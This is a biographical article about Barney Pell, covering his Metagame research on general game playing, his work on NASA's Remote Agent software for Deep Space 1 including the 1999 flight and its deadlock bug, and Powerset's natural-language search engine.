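# Barney Pell: from general game playing to NASA, Powerset and Singularity University

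## Early career and Cambridge research on programs that play unfamiliar games

Barney Pell (born 1968) is an American computer scientist, entrepreneur and investor. For his 1993 Cambridge doctorate, he did early work on programs that play unfamiliar games. He then joined NASA's Ames Research Center in California, where he worked on software that let a spacecraft operate on its own. He later led the search company Powerset until Microsoft bought it in 2008, and became an associate founder of Singularity University, a Silicon Valley organisation that teaches about fast-changing technologies. Accounts of his career repeatedly use three terms. Narrow AI is software built for one task, such as playing chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and do a wide range of tasks. The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which smarter-than-human intelligence changes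 the world in unpredictable ways.

Pell earned his first degree at Stanford University in 1989, in symbolic systems, which combines computer science with linguistics, philosophy and psychology. He went to Trinity College, Cambridge, on a Marshall Scholarship, which pays for Americans to study in Britain, and Steve Pulman and Manny Rayner supervised his doctorate. According to biographical notes, he also worked at the research institute SRI International, in its Artificial Intelligence Center, on the Core Language Engine, a program that turned English sentences into logical formulas. Language processing later became his business. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Barney Pell* lists two papers from 1991, one on the design of a bridge-playing program and one on learning in the game of Go.

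### The case against single-game programs

Games attracted AI researchers partly because, if better thinking wins more games, researchers can test rival theories of intelligence by turning them into programs that play each other. In *METAGAME*, a paper that NASA Ames helped to fund, Pell (1992) argued that winning no longer reliably showed better thinking by the program. People studied the game, decided what mattered in it and wrote their conclusions into the program, so its wins reflected the programmers' thinking at least as much as its own.

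Pell posed a thought experiment, the Gamer's Dilemma, to show how little general advice the field had to give. A researcher learns that he will soon receive the rules of some game, which a group of people and programs already play at a high level. He has a fixed time to write a program, may not talk to the group beforehand, and will be paid according to how many games the program wins or draws against random members of the group. Pell asked what experts in computer game-playing should tell him. Their methods are more general if more of their advice holds for any game he might receive.

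The most specialised approach to playing games by computer is to keep a list of games and the program to use for each, such as Deep Thought, a leading chess machine of the day, for chess. This works well, but only for games on the list. A better approach is game-tree search, in which the program looks ahead through its own moves and the opponent's replies, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself. In a hard game, the search has to stop long before the end, so the program needs an evaluation function, a formula that scores board positions, to compare possible moves. Somebody must choose the features in that formula and their weights, and the field had little to offer on features beyond a few candidates such as mobility, the number of moves a side has available. Knowledge-based search, in which the program pursues goals and subgoals, didn't help the researcher either, because it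 first required finding a human who already understood the game.

Pell argued that before a program can enumerate a database of positions, a person must work out how to list them systematically, how to leave out the impossible and symmetrical ones, and whether the computer has the resources for the rest. The person therefore arguably does much of the analysis, even though the method looks more automatic because a program does the enumerating.

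Pell objected that nobody could compare results in the machine learning of the time, because each researcher used a different game, representation and amount of hand-built knowledge. His deeper objection was that most learning programs improved by watching or playing strong opponents, which doesn't explain how the opponents became strong. He gave the example of the passed pawn in chess, which has no enemy pawn in its way to promotion. A program could learn its value by seeing one become a queen and win the game. But promotion takes a long run of careful moves that seldom happens unless a player is trying for it, so two "lazy" learners, each waiting for the other to demonstrate, would never see it.

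In hindsight, this is the weakest part of the argument. It holds for the lazy learners he described, but learning without experts was already working elsewhere. Gerald Tesauro of IBM had trained a backgammon program, TD-Gammon, from scratch by having it play against a copy of itself. In December 1993, Pell himself forwarded a bibliography that describes the method to the mailing list that Frank (1993) had announced in *New mailing list for the Computer Game-Playing community*. The worry about passed pawns was still reasonable, because the dice in backgammon push a program into positions it would never have chosen, and chess has no dice.

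### Metagame

Pell changed the problem so that winning would again be evidence about the program. In Metagame, the organisers first define a class of games and publish a generator, a program that produces new games in that class at random. Programmers know the class and the generator when they write their players, but not the games. At the tournament, the generator produces the games, the players receive the rules, and after that no person may help. Each player analyses the rules for a set time, then plays many contests of every game against the other entrants, with a short pause after each contest to learn from it. The player that has won the most contests wins the tournament. Pell suggested 24 hours for the first analysis, 20 minutes for each contest and three minutes between contests. The figures were arbitrary, as he acknowledged, because nobody knows how long a good move takes in a new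 game.

Although a person could design better games, a public generator lets everyone know what sort of game to expect. Programmers would have trouble guessing what inventive human designers would come up with. Some generated games will be dull, but this did not much trouble Pell, because programs do not get bored. He also thought a program that could declare a game uninteresting would be showing "a true sign of intelligence".

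Choosing the class of games is harder. If it is too narrow, such as chess with different starting positions, programmers can analyse the games in advance and build the results into their programs, which defeats the purpose. If it is so wide that it includes every game a programming language can express, a random generator will rarely produce a playable one. Pell wanted a class that contained several games people actually play and an unlimited supply of others with a recognisable shared structure.

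### Symmetric chess-like games

A companion paper, *METAGAME in Symmetric Chess-Like Games* (Pell, 1992), defined the class of games Pell settled on as two-player games on rectangular boards in which both sides see everything. The rules of each game are written for White only, and Black's rules follow by turning the board around. On a board with X columns and Y rows, the square (x, y) becomes (X − x + 1, Y − y + 1), and every move reverses direction. This makes the games symmetrical between the players, however strange the pieces are.

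A piece moves along a direction vector (dx, dy), meaning dx squares to the right and dy squares forward. It can do so in three ways. A leaper jumps straight to the target square and ignores whatever stands between. A rider repeats the same leap as long as the squares it lands on along the way are empty. A hopper has to pass over other pieces, as a checkers piece does when it captures. The definition of a piece then names which of three symmetries apply to its vector:

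- forward changes (dx, dy) to (dx, −dy)
- side changes (dx, dy) to (−dx, dy)
- rotate changes (dx, dy) to (dy, dx)

The piece may use every vector that the program can produce by applying these operations repeatedly. For a leap of (1, 2) with all three symmetries, the side symmetry adds (−1, 2), and the forward symmetry then adds (1, −2) and (−1, −2). Rotation swaps the numbers in each of these four vectors, adding (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). Further applications add no new vectors, and these eight are the moves of a chess knight. With the side symmetry alone, the leap gives only (1, 2) and (−1, 2), the two moves of the knight in shogi, or Japanese chess. The same few elements describe many familiar pieces.

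| Piece (ordinary moves) | Type | Vector | Symmetries | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess knight | leap | (1, 2) | all three | 8 |
| Shogi knight | leap | (1, 2) | side | 2 |
| Shogi lance | ride | (0, 1) | none | 1 |
| Chess rook | ride | (0, 1) | rotate, side | 4 |
| Checkers man | leap | (1, 1) | side | 2 |
| Checkers king | leap | (1, 1) | forward, side | 4 |

A piece may capture along different lines from those it moves along. It can take an enemy piece by landing on it, hopping over it or moving directly away from it. The captured piece may leave the game, or one of the players may keep it and put it back on the board later, as in shogi. A game can make captures compulsory. A piece promotes when it reaches a certain row, and the rules determine what it may become and which player chooses. A player wins by reaching a goal, which can be that a named side has no legal move, that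 no pieces of a certain description remain on the board, or that a certain piece stands on a certain square. A game may combine several such goals. The game is a draw if both players reach a goal at once or if 500 moves pass without a winner.

Not all real games fit the format perfectly. Pell left out castling and the en passant capture in chess because he could find no natural way to generalise them. His version of chess also lets a player move into check and lose the king, which blurs the difference between checkmate and stalemate. Still, *METAGAME Game-Playing Workbench 2.0.0*, the description of his public software, lists eight known games translated into the format, including noughts and crosses and a version of chess that players try to lose.

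The generator follows the grammar of the class and makes a weighted random choice wherever the grammar allows one. For example, a movement is a leap with probability 0.4, a ride with probability 0.4 and a hop with probability 0.2. Another setting controls whether a piece gets one more kind of movement. If the generator stops with probability p after each one, a piece has exactly n kinds of movement with probability p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so more complicated pieces are rarer. The generator picks the names of the pieces first, so the rules for one piece can refer to another.

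One product of this process was a game that Pell named turncoat-chess. On a five-by-five board, each player has one slug, two termites and two fireflies. A player wins by having no legal move at the start of their turn, so the aim is to get rid of one's own pieces. Pieces can capture their own side, and a termite or firefly that reaches the far row promotes and then changes owner. Pell spent 20 minutes on the game and found a simple plan, which is to use a firefly to capture the rest of one's own pieces and then give it away by promoting it. He also found that the opponent can counter this by handing over several slugs at the last moment, since slugs move badly and are hard to lose. Although Pell did this analysis himself rather than with a program, the game is a good test case because the usual chess habit of counting one's pieces and wanting more of them is wrong here.

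### Metagamer

Metagamer was Pell's own entrant. His doctoral thesis, *Strategy generation and evaluation for meta-game playing* (1993), explains that the program reads the rules of a game and uses them to build a fast internal representation and an evaluation function. It then passes both to a search engine that is the same for every game.

A program that consults a fully general definition of "legal move" at every step is slow, because it checks possibilities that don't exist in the game being played. Pell (1993), in *Logic programming for general game-playing*, solved this by automatically specialising the general definition for each game, using two standard techniques, abstract interpretation and partial evaluation. Partial evaluation takes a general program and the part of its input that is already known, does in advance all the work that depends only on that part, and produces a smaller,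 specialised program. If no piece in a game hops, for example, it can remove the code for hopping before play begins.

Metagamer builds its evaluation function by applying general knowledge about games to the rules of a particular game, and the results include a value for each type of piece. A simple mobility calculation illustrates how rules can yield such values. It is not Metagamer's formula, though Pell did post about "deriving piece values from mobility" to a chess newsgroup in August 1993. On an empty chessboard, a leap of (1, 2) stays on the board from 7 × 6 = 42 of the 64 squares. A chess knight has eight such leaps, so it averages 8 × 42 / 64 = 5.25 moves. A piece with only the shogi knight's two leaps averages about 1.3 and ought to be worth far less. The same count gives a bishop 8.75 and a rook 14. The values of knight, bishop and rook are therefore in the ratio 3 to 5 to 8, whereas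 chess books usually put them at 3, 3 and 5. These estimates are crude, but they require no information about chess beyond how the pieces move.

According to the thesis, Metagamer's piece values were "qualitatively similar" to those that experts use in known games, and Pell believed it was the first program to derive useful piece values from the rules of different games. He tested it on generated games that he had not seen before the competition. The program's knowledge proved useful, and it played competitively the first time it tried each game. In chess and checkers, it played against people and specialised programs, and used general principles to arrive at some strategies that were built into the specialised programs. "Competitively" is a vague term, and these findings don't show that Metagamer was as strong as the champion programs for either game. The generated games are better evidence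 for Pell's thesis, because anyone who writes a program to play chess-like games knows a good deal about chess, and some of that knowledge will influence the program.

Metagamer did not learn from experience, as Pell states explicitly in his thesis, although the Chessprogramming wiki credits it with learning chess, checkers and other games. People also supplied its general knowledge. Pell had the program, rather than the programmer, work out how that knowledge applied to a given set of rules, which is a good part of game analysis but not all of it.

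A reader of Pell's newsgroup announcement of the thesis objected that piece values can change during a game and do not always add up, since two bishops on squares of opposite colours are worth more than two on the same colour. Pell agreed that fixed values could be improved in many ways, and said that they were only one component of Metagamer's evaluation function. He also conceded that many chess variants have peculiar rules that his grammar could not easily express.

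Mike Gherrity's doctoral thesis, which he announced in January 1994 on the list that Frank ran, described a program that used a neural network to learn an evaluation function by playing. He tried it on noughts and crosses, connect-four and chess. Metagamer lacked this ability to learn, but it could read the rules of a new game, whereas somebody had to rewrite the part of Gherrity's program that generated legal moves each time.

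### What came after

Metagame died out, but the idea came back in 2005 with an annual competition in general game playing, in which a single program must play many games given only their rules. Michael Genesereth of Stanford University led the effort. Pell, Genesereth and Nathaniel Love wrote the article that introduced the competition, and it opens with Pell's 1992 argument in nearly the same words. Jay Scott (2013), in *Metagame and General Game Playing*, admired Pell's idea but called his class of chess-like games ad hoc, "long and complicated and full of special cases". The Stanford competition addressed that objection by using a general logical language for describing games, in which chess takes about four pages. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Building AI to Play by Any Rules*, entrants had five or ten minutes to study the rules and a minute for each move. The first generation of players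 relied on mobility. From 2007 a second generation tried out random continuations and counted which moves led to wins, and a third put more effort into analysing the rules before play began, which is close to what Metagamer did. Humans were competitive with the programs in 2005 but had not beaten them since, as of that report, which covered a January 2015 conference.

Pell's generator also influenced later generators. *Mapping Chess Aesthetics onto Procedurally Generated Chess-like Games* names the early research on chess-like games as its inspiration. Pell's generator chose rules at random and did not check whether they made a good game. The newer one evolves rules and uses game-playing programs to test them for strategic depth.

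DeepMind's AlphaZero, the best-known program to master several board games, resembles Metagamer but had to be trained separately for each game. It learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with no expert to imitate, so the old worry about passed pawns doesn't apply. But its training took millions of games on thousands of specialised chips, whereas Metagamer worked from the rules and played no practice games. Nenad Tomašev and colleagues came closer to Metagamer's subject in a 2020 paper that used AlphaZero to explore alternative rules for chess, but they still had to train a new player from the beginning for each set of rules.

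## Autonomous spacecraft software at NASA Ames

Pell worked at NASA's Ames Research Center from 1993 to 1998, spent four years at technology companies, and returned to Ames as a research manager from 2002 to 2005. During his first period there, he led development of one part of Remote Agent, the software that planned and carried out activities and diagnosed faults aboard the Deep Space 1 spacecraft. The title page of *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, by Pell, Sawyer and colleagues, shows that he was then working at Ames through the Research Institute for Advanced Computer Science, which an association of universities ran there under an agreement with NASA.

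### Why a spacecraft has to act alone

When Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, the spacecraft was more than 96 million kilometres from Earth, according to NASA. A radio signal takes over five minutes to travel that far, so even an instant reply to a fault report would reach the spacecraft nearly eleven minutes after the fault. In practice the wait is longer, because many missions share NASA's deep-space antennas and a spacecraft can pass behind a planet. *The New Millennium Remote Agent* (Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues, 1998), a paper Pell co-wrote, gives the example of Cassini, which had to enter orbit around Saturn while the planet blocked the radio link.

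Operators traditionally send a spacecraft a list of commands with a time for each. If something breaks, the spacecraft usually puts itself into a safe state and waits for people to work out what happened. Automatic responses are expensive to prepare, so engineers prepare them only for the few manoeuvres that cannot wait. Missions like Cassini cost over a billion dollars and needed ground crews of 100 to 300 people, whereas NASA now wanted missions for under 100 million dollars with small crews. But the small crew that operated Sojourner, the rover that landed on Mars in 1997, grew so tired in two months that they made mistakes in their commands.

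Engineers can't write every response in advance because a spacecraft can be in too many different states. NASA's validation report, *Remote Agent Experiment* by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, lists twelve power switches in the software's model of Deep Space 1. Each can be in any of seven conditions, such as on, off, stuck on or stuck off, so the switches alone have 7¹², or about 13.8 billion, combinations. Most will never occur, and engineers normally cope by assuming that only one thing breaks at a time, but that assumption may not hold on a long mission.

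Pell and his co-authors wanted the software to work out its responses on board by reasoning from a description of the spacecraft. Many AI researchers thought this hopeless for anything that had to react quickly, because even simple-looking problems of planning and deduction can take impractically long to solve in the worst case. Muscettola and colleagues answered with experiments from the early 1990s, in which programs solved most logic problems quickly and researchers had to search for hard ones. They inferred that real problems would mostly be manageable if the designers kept the reasoning tightly constrained, though they could not guarantee this for any particular problem.

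In 1995, as a first trial, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre in Pasadena that runs many planetary missions, gave AI researchers five months to build a complete control system. It had to steer a simulated, simplified version of the Cassini spacecraft into orbit around Saturn even if any single component failed. *An Autonomous Spacecraft Agent Prototype*, by Pell, Bernard and colleagues, describes the system. Its success won Remote Agent a place on Deep Space 1, a mission for testing new technologies. In 1997 the mission switched to flight software adapted from an earlier Mars lander, and reduced Remote Agent from part of the main control system to an experiment of six days at most. By the time Remote Agent flew, the work had cost 8 million dollars.

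### The planner and the diagnosis system

Remote Agent consisted of a planner, an executive and a diagnosis system. Each was a general reasoning program that used a model of the particular spacecraft, so a later mission could keep the programs and replace the models. Metagamer had similarly separated its general program from the rules of each game.

The planner started from goals and the current state of the spacecraft and produced a schedule. It used a model of what each activity required. When the ion engine was thrusting, for instance, the spacecraft had to hold a constant direction, the engine had to be in standby immediately before and after, and 2,416 watts had to be available. The planner kept adding activities and constraints until the plan met every requirement, and undid earlier choices when it reached a dead end. It left start and end times open within limits, so a small delay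 would not ruin the plan. The plans for the flight contained only 15 to 25 activities, yet each plan took 50 to 90 minutes to generate on about a quarter of the spacecraft's processor, which was acceptable for planning the next day but far too slow for an emergency.

The diagnosis system, Livingstone, worked faster and with less detail. Its model listed each component's possible working and failed conditions and described their effects on the sensors in coarse terms, such as whether a current was zero. Livingstone tracked the commands sent to the hardware, compared the expected effects with the sensor readings, and looked for the most likely combination of conditions that fitted the commands and readings. Because sensors can also fail, the model treated them as components. It also gave most components an "unknown" failure compatible with any behaviour, so Livingstone could diagnose faults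 nobody had foreseen. Livingstone then used the same model to find the least demanding repair.

### The executive

Pell worked on the executive, which carried out plans and responded when a step failed. He and Erann Gat, a computer scientist at JPL, presented it as their joint work in *Smart executives for autonomous spacecraft* (Gat and Pell, 1998).

A conventional sequencer, the program that issues a spacecraft's commands, sends each one at a set time. The executive instead treated a goal as a state to maintain for a period, such as keeping a device on from time X to time Y. When a task switched the device on, it also placed a lock on that condition. The executive kept a database of the spacecraft's state, which it updated from the sensors and from Livingstone's inferences. If an update contradicted a lock, the executive interrupted every task that relied on the locked condition and tried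 to restore it, using either its own recovery procedure or one from Livingstone. If this worked in time, the interrupted tasks resumed without the planner's involvement. If the deadline passed, the executive put the spacecraft into a safe standby state and requested a new plan.

Plans described activities in general terms, and the executive broke them down into commands as it ran. Programmers wrote the procedures in a special language and could supply several methods for one activity. To reach a given level of thrust from standby, for example, the executive made sure the power was on, sent the thrust command, waited for confirmation and only then changed the way the spacecraft controlled its orientation. If the engine was already thrusting, the executive only sent the new level. Because the executive chose the method at the last moment, the planner did not need to predict the engine's exact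 state.

The executive also had to run many tasks at once, which complicated repairs. On Deep Space 1, the engine and the solar panels each had a pivoting mount, and one electronics board connected both mounts to the main computer. Switching the board off and on could restore contact with the engine's mount, but it also temporarily cut off control of the solar panels. The executive therefore had to account for all the other tasks under way when it made a repair. It also allocated resources that the plan had not already assigned, making tasks wait for them and suspending or ending tasks when a breakdown made a resource unavailable.

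Pell and colleagues argued for what they called variable autonomy, in which operators on the ground could give the software as much independence as they wanted and take tighter control when they needed to. The executive could run a traditional list of commands, a plan prepared on Earth, or a plan from the onboard planner. Missions probably would not have accepted the software without this flexibility, which also proved useful when the flight went wrong.

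### From a goal to a new plan

One goal on Deep Space 1 was to spend an hour a day working out the spacecraft's course. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), an earlier version of the validation report, describes how the system handled this goal. According to the planner's model, the task required photographs of certain asteroids. The planner obtained a list of suitable asteroids from the navigation software, scheduled the photographs and added a turn if the camera would be facing the wrong way. The executive then broke the photography into individual camera commands and checked throughout that the camera stayed on.

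For the flight, the team arranged false readings to make the camera's power switch appear stuck on. The plan included turning the camera off after the photographs. After that command is sent, Livingstone's model predicts that the current will fall to zero. If the sensor still reads 0.3 amps, for example, Livingstone uses only the fact that this is above zero to infer that the switch is probably still on. It first recommends repeating the command, which is the easiest remedy. In the test scenario the repeats also failed, and Livingstone eventually classed the switch as permanently stuck. The executive could no longer complete the plan, so it discarded the rest, put the spacecraft in standby and gave the planner the current state, including the broken switch. The new plan pursued the remaining goals with the camera left on and allowed for the camera's power use.

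This fault was also convenient for the mission's managers, who were worried about temperature changes in the camera and did not want Remote Agent to turn it off after each use.

### The flight in May 1999

The team had one week to fly Remote Agent. A fault had put the spacecraft into its safe state on May 6, before the experiment began, and the repair took about a week. The mission also needed time to prepare for an asteroid encounter in July. The team dropped a 12-hour warm-up and went straight to a two-day test, compressed from the six days originally planned.

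The test began on the morning of Monday, May 17. The planner's first search backtracked much more than it had in a rehearsal the day before, which alarmed the team, since the conditions were supposed to be identical. The spacecraft's file of asteroid targets turned out to differ from the copy on the ground, so the planner had correctly solved a slightly different problem. Remote Agent went on to handle the camera fault, photograph asteroids and start the ion engine. At about seven on Tuesday morning, the team realised that the software had not turned the engine off.

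The spacecraft was in no danger, and the fault was in the software. Remote Agent sent a message to Earth for each significant event, including messages between its own parts. Bernard and colleagues explain that the team could see at once that the program was still running but had stopped executing the plan. This ruled out a deliberate abandonment of the plan or the failure of one command. The team used the executive's low-level commands to gather more information, stopped the experiment, and had found the cause by late afternoon. Two of the executive's threads, sequences of instructions running side by side, depended on signals from each other. The code lacked a critical section, a safeguard that prevents one thread from interfering with another at a delicate moment. If the two ran in an unlucky order, each waited for the other's signal and neither could continue, a condition called deadlock.

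JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) gave the software much of the credit for this diagnosis, and quoted Nicola Muscettola of Ames as saying that it had provided a list of possible reasons for the bug. The validation report suggests instead that people made the diagnosis from good telemetry. Livingstone had models of the spacecraft's hardware but not of the executive's code.

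According to Muscettola, the bug had never appeared in about 3,000 runs on the ground. The team had focused its tests on the models and tested the reasoning programs mainly as a by-product, because it assumed that code which had worked for years was probably sound. Bernard and colleagues concluded that such programs need formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that certain errors cannot occur. The team had chosen its tests of the planner more carefully. A new plan might have to start at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two days, so the team worked out when the shape of the plan would change and ran 88 tests around those moments. From the results, it estimated that the planner would fail to find a plan in time at about 0.5% of possible starting points, and it prepared a procedure for those cases.

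Programmers quickly wrote a correction for the deadlock, but the mission's managers refused to send it, because nobody had tested it enough. The team instead spent about ten hours overnight preparing a new six-hour test to cover the remaining objectives. It ran on Friday, May 21, with the bug still in place, and the deadlock did not recur. Remote Agent dealt with three more simulated faults:

- When an electronics unit stopped communicating, it reset the unit.
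- When a sensor gave a false reading, it identified the sensor as the broken part and not the device that the sensor was measuring.
- When a thruster valve stuck shut, it inferred from the spacecraft's drift that one of two valves had failed, and switched to a way of steering that worked whichever one it was.

In a separate error during the same test, a message about the ion engine got lost on its way to Remote Agent, which then had a wrong estimate of the engine's state. The wrong estimate did no harm, and the team never found out why the message was lost.

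NASA reported that the experiment had met 100% of its objectives, which included planning on board, replanning after a failure, maintaining required conditions despite faults and accepting changed goals from the ground. The 100% figure means that Remote Agent demonstrated each ability, but it does not measure reliability. JPL counted 29 hours of operation in the first test and six in the second, and in those 35 hours the software stalled once and lost track of the engine once. According to the validation report's log, the first run lasted about 62 hours, until Wednesday evening. JPL probably stopped counting when the team paused the experiment on Tuesday afternoon.

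### Pell's share of the work

Pell had left NASA before Remote Agent first ran together with the flight software in November 1998. Engineers were still adjusting the executive's models in early 1999, so his colleagues finished the integration, flew the experiment and traced the deadlock. The bug was in the executive, whose development Pell had led, but the published accounts do not attribute the faulty code to anyone.

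An older biography on VideoLectures, a site for recorded talks, calls him project lead for the executive, while later biographies call him the architect of the whole experiment. NASA's lists of contributors do not settle which description is right. The validation report does not include Pell among its 13 authors but thanks him among 20 other people for direct contributions. The magazine Tech Briefs lists him among 32 people who did the work, without giving their roles. It omits Muscettola, whose name is on most of the main papers, so the list is incomplete.

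The papers are better evidence. Pell is the first author of the paper describing the 1995 prototype, followed by seven colleagues in alphabetical order, which suggests that he led the writing. The 1998 paper on the full architecture lists its four authors alphabetically and does not single anyone out in the text. Pell was clearly one of the architects of Remote Agent, but these documents do not show that he was "the architect."

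Remote Agent won NASA's Software of the Year award in 1999, according to NASA's list of winners. Some accounts give the year as 1997, but the winner listed for that year is a simulation program from JPL. JPL's *Futuristic Software Demonstrated On Deep Space 1 Wins NASA Award* (1999) reported that Remote Agent shared the prize with Genoa, a program that predicts how materials age and fail.

### Research manager, 2002 to 2005

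After his return, Pell managed research instead of building one system. VideoLectures lists him as a technical area manager responsible for areas including search, spoken dialogue systems, collaborative knowledge management and the semantic web, an effort to put information online in a form programs can interpret. According to biographical notes, he had a staff of about 80 scientists. A profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy credits him with "about a decade" as a technology leader at NASA, but the two dated periods add up to about eight years.

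The notes call his area Collaborative and Assistant Systems, but an Ames publication from about 2004 lists Pell as the contact for Mission Operations and Crew Assistance. These may be names for the same group at different times. The publication describes the work as human-centred computing, decision support, knowledge management and interfaces that combine modes of communication such as speech and touch. Much of this work was about helping people find and use information, and was closer to the work of the search company he founded next than to flying a spacecraft.

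His area's contribution to particular missions is less clear. Operators on the ground used a version of Remote Agent's planner to plan the work of the Mars Exploration Rovers, according to the NASA wiki on Fandom. That connects the rovers with the project of Pell's first period, but does not show that the group he managed in the second contributed to the rovers' planning software. Both biographies list spoken dialogue systems among his responsibilities, but neither they nor NASA's short description of his area mentions the system that astronauts used on the International Space Station. These sources show at most that he managed research in the field.

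## Startups, Powerset and Microsoft

Between his two periods at NASA, Pell worked in business. From 1998 to 2000 he was chief strategist and vice president of business development at StockMaster.com, a website with share prices and charts. The magazine publisher Red Herring bought StockMaster.com in March 2000. Pell then held the same titles at WhizBang Labs until 2002. WhizBang Labs wrote programs to extract structured information, such as job openings, from ordinary web pages.

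In 2005 Pell left NASA and became entrepreneur in residence at the Mayfield Fund, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm. Venture firms give this post to people looking for a company to start. Pell started Powerset in San Francisco that August and incorporated it in October, according to IT World Canada. He was chief executive. His co-founders were Steve Newcomb, the chief operating officer, and Lorenzo Thione, the product architect, who had worked in language processing.

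Powerset's product was natural-language search, which analyses the grammar and meaning of questions and documents instead of only matching keywords. The company licensed its central technology from the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), a Xerox subsidiary that had worked on language processing for 30 years. Negotiations began in September 2005, and the two sides announced the licence in February 2007. In return, PARC received shares in Powerset, royalties and research funding. Ron Kaplan, who had led PARC's language team, joined Powerset as chief technology and scientific officer.

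### From sentences to an index of facts

*Fact-Based Indexing for Natural Language Search* (van den Berg, Bobrow and colleagues, 2009), a patent application that lists Pell among its six inventors, describes the method. The software splits a document into sentences and looks for names, first by checking lists and then by guessing. For example, "John R. Walters" is probably a name because John is a known first name, R. a possible initial and Walters a possible surname. PARC's parser then uses the rules of English grammar to find each sentence's subject, verb and object.

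The software then works out who did what to whom. In "Mary washes the cat", Mary is the agent, who performs the action, and the cat is the patient, which undergoes it. The software also divides a sentence into separate facts. "Mary washes the red cat" yields one fact about washing and another about the cat's colour. Both use the same identifier for the cat, so the program can link them. The software also adds synonyms and more general terms for the words. If a sentence has several possible readings, the index keeps them all.

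An ordinary search engine's index lists where each word occurs. Powerset's index also recorded the word's role in the sentence. When someone typed a question, the software parsed it the same way, treated the question word as a blank and looked for facts that could fill it.

In the patent application's example, someone types "who bought PeopleSoft" to find out which company bought the software maker. One result from a keyword search engine is a sentence about J. Williams, an officer who founded the company Vantive, "which was bought by PeopleSoft in 1999, which in turn was purchased by Oracle". The engine puts "who", "bought" and "PeopleSoft" in bold, but not the answer, Oracle, and the "who" refers to Williams, not the buyer. Powerset's method would divide the same sentence into three facts and compare each with the pattern "someone bought PeopleSoft".

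| Agent | Action | Patient | Fits the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J. Williams | found | Vantive | No |
| PeopleSoft | buy | Vantive | No, because PeopleSoft is the buyer |
| Oracle | purchase | PeopleSoft | Yes, if the index links "purchase" to "buy" |

The engine can then highlight Oracle. This depends on the parser connecting the second "which" to PeopleSoft, although the grammar also allows Vantive. Because the index keeps every reading, a search for who bought Vantive might bring up Oracle as well as PeopleSoft.

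The working system combined this method with conventional search. Scott Prevost, Powerset's head of product, explained in *Microsoft’s Scott Prevost Interviewed by Eric Enge* (2009) that a machine-learning program ranked results using matches of meaning along with keywords and other properties of the page. If the parser failed on a sentence, the engine still indexed its words. Powerset could give different answers to "who defeated Hulk Hogan" and "who did Hulk Hogan defeat", but it largely ignored negation, so a question about when something happened could match a sentence stating that it had not. *Powerset’s natural language search system* (2012), a former employee's account, mentions "lots of" fallback to keywords and describes the output more as summaries tailored to the question than as answers.

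### The cost of parsing the web

To index keywords, a program only has to note each word and its position, but a parser has to work out how the words belong together. There are 4,862 ways to group ten words into nested pairs, and about 1.8 billion ways to group twenty. Grammar rules out nearly all of them, and good parsers avoid examining them one by one, but parsing still takes much more computation than indexing keywords. Powerset's software also had to look up word meanings and decide what each pronoun referred to.

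Prevost told Enge that this made indexing 10 to 100 times more expensive, depending on how much analysis the company chose to do. The former employee put the increase at perhaps 100 times. Answering a question cost only slightly more than in keyword search, because the software had already done most of the analysis during indexing and only had to parse the question.

The web was a far larger job than Wikipedia. Search Engine Land's *Powerset Launches “Understanding Engine” For Wikipedia Content* reported that Powerset needed about a month to process Wikipedia's 2.5 million pages, whereas the web had more than 20 billion. Mark Johnson of Powerset disputed the month in a comment on The Google Cache's *PowerSet Will Never Be a Google Killer*, and said that the analysis took "a few days". The web had about 8,000 times as many pages, so the same machines would have needed about 66 years to process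 it once if "a few days" means three, or more than 650 years at a month per Wikipedia. These figures are rough because pages differ in length. Computers can parse different pages at the same time, so Powerset could have covered the web in a month at the faster rate with 800 times as many machines, though many of the pages would have changed by then.

### Funding and promises

Powerset raised $12.5 million in 2006 from Foundation Capital and the Founders Fund, at a valuation of $42.5 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft rumored to be buying Powerset* (2008). The company celebrated with a party at a San Francisco restaurant, where one investor recited a poem that ended with Google telling its users to "Go ask Powerset". Earlier backers included Esther Dyson, a former chairman of the internet's naming authority, and Sean Parker of Facebook.

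Early in 2007, Powerset's Pell predicted that in ten years people would see keyword search as a thing of the past. In E-Commerce Times' *PARC Licenses Search System, Aims to Upstage Google*, he promised capabilities that would turn the existing statistical approach "on its head". He was more cautious with IT World Canada, calling the extraction of meaning from text "an incredibly hard problem", but according to the article, the search engine was still expected to go live by the end of the year.

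Specialists were doubtful. Fernando Pereira, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out that even the best language systems, including PARC's, made many mistakes. Pell spoke to computational linguists in Prague that summer. In the abstract of his talk, *Powerset and Natural Language Search*, he acknowledged that the idea needed advances in several technologies and that the company would have to manage users' expectations. The former employee reported hearing from others that a number of researchers walked out during the talk.

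Powerset opened a test site in September 2007 but missed its target of a full launch that year. In November it announced that Newcomb was leaving and that Pell would move from chief executive to chief technology officer. It was still looking for a new chief executive when the product came out the following May, as ABC News' *Powerset Unveils Test Version of Google-killer* (2008) reported. Pell therefore led the company for about two years and was its chief technology officer when Microsoft bought it.

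### The launch on Wikipedia

Powerset's search engine opened to the public on May 12, 2008. It covered only the English Wikipedia and Freebase, a database of structured facts. Prevost told Enge that the company started with Wikipedia because it covered almost every subject, which showed that the method was not limited to one field, and because its sentences were well enough written to parse easily. He also said the company couldn't afford the hardware for a bigger index. Pell told Reuters that 2008 would be the year such technologies reached "widespread consumer use" (*Web start-up unveils semantic Wikipedia search tool*, Mail & Guardian, 2008). Powerset had 60 employees at the time and no advertising staff, although it planned to make its money from advertising.

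Reviewers found that the central idea worked on some questions. Boulton (2008), in *Powerset Holds Promise for Semantic Search*, asked "When did earthquakes hit Tokyo?" and got a result about an earthquake that "struck" the city, which an exact search for "hit" would have missed. The engine also displayed short facts, called Factz, and could collect them from several articles. A search for Henry VIII linked him to Pendennis Castle through the article on Falmouth, although his own article did not mention that he had built the castle.

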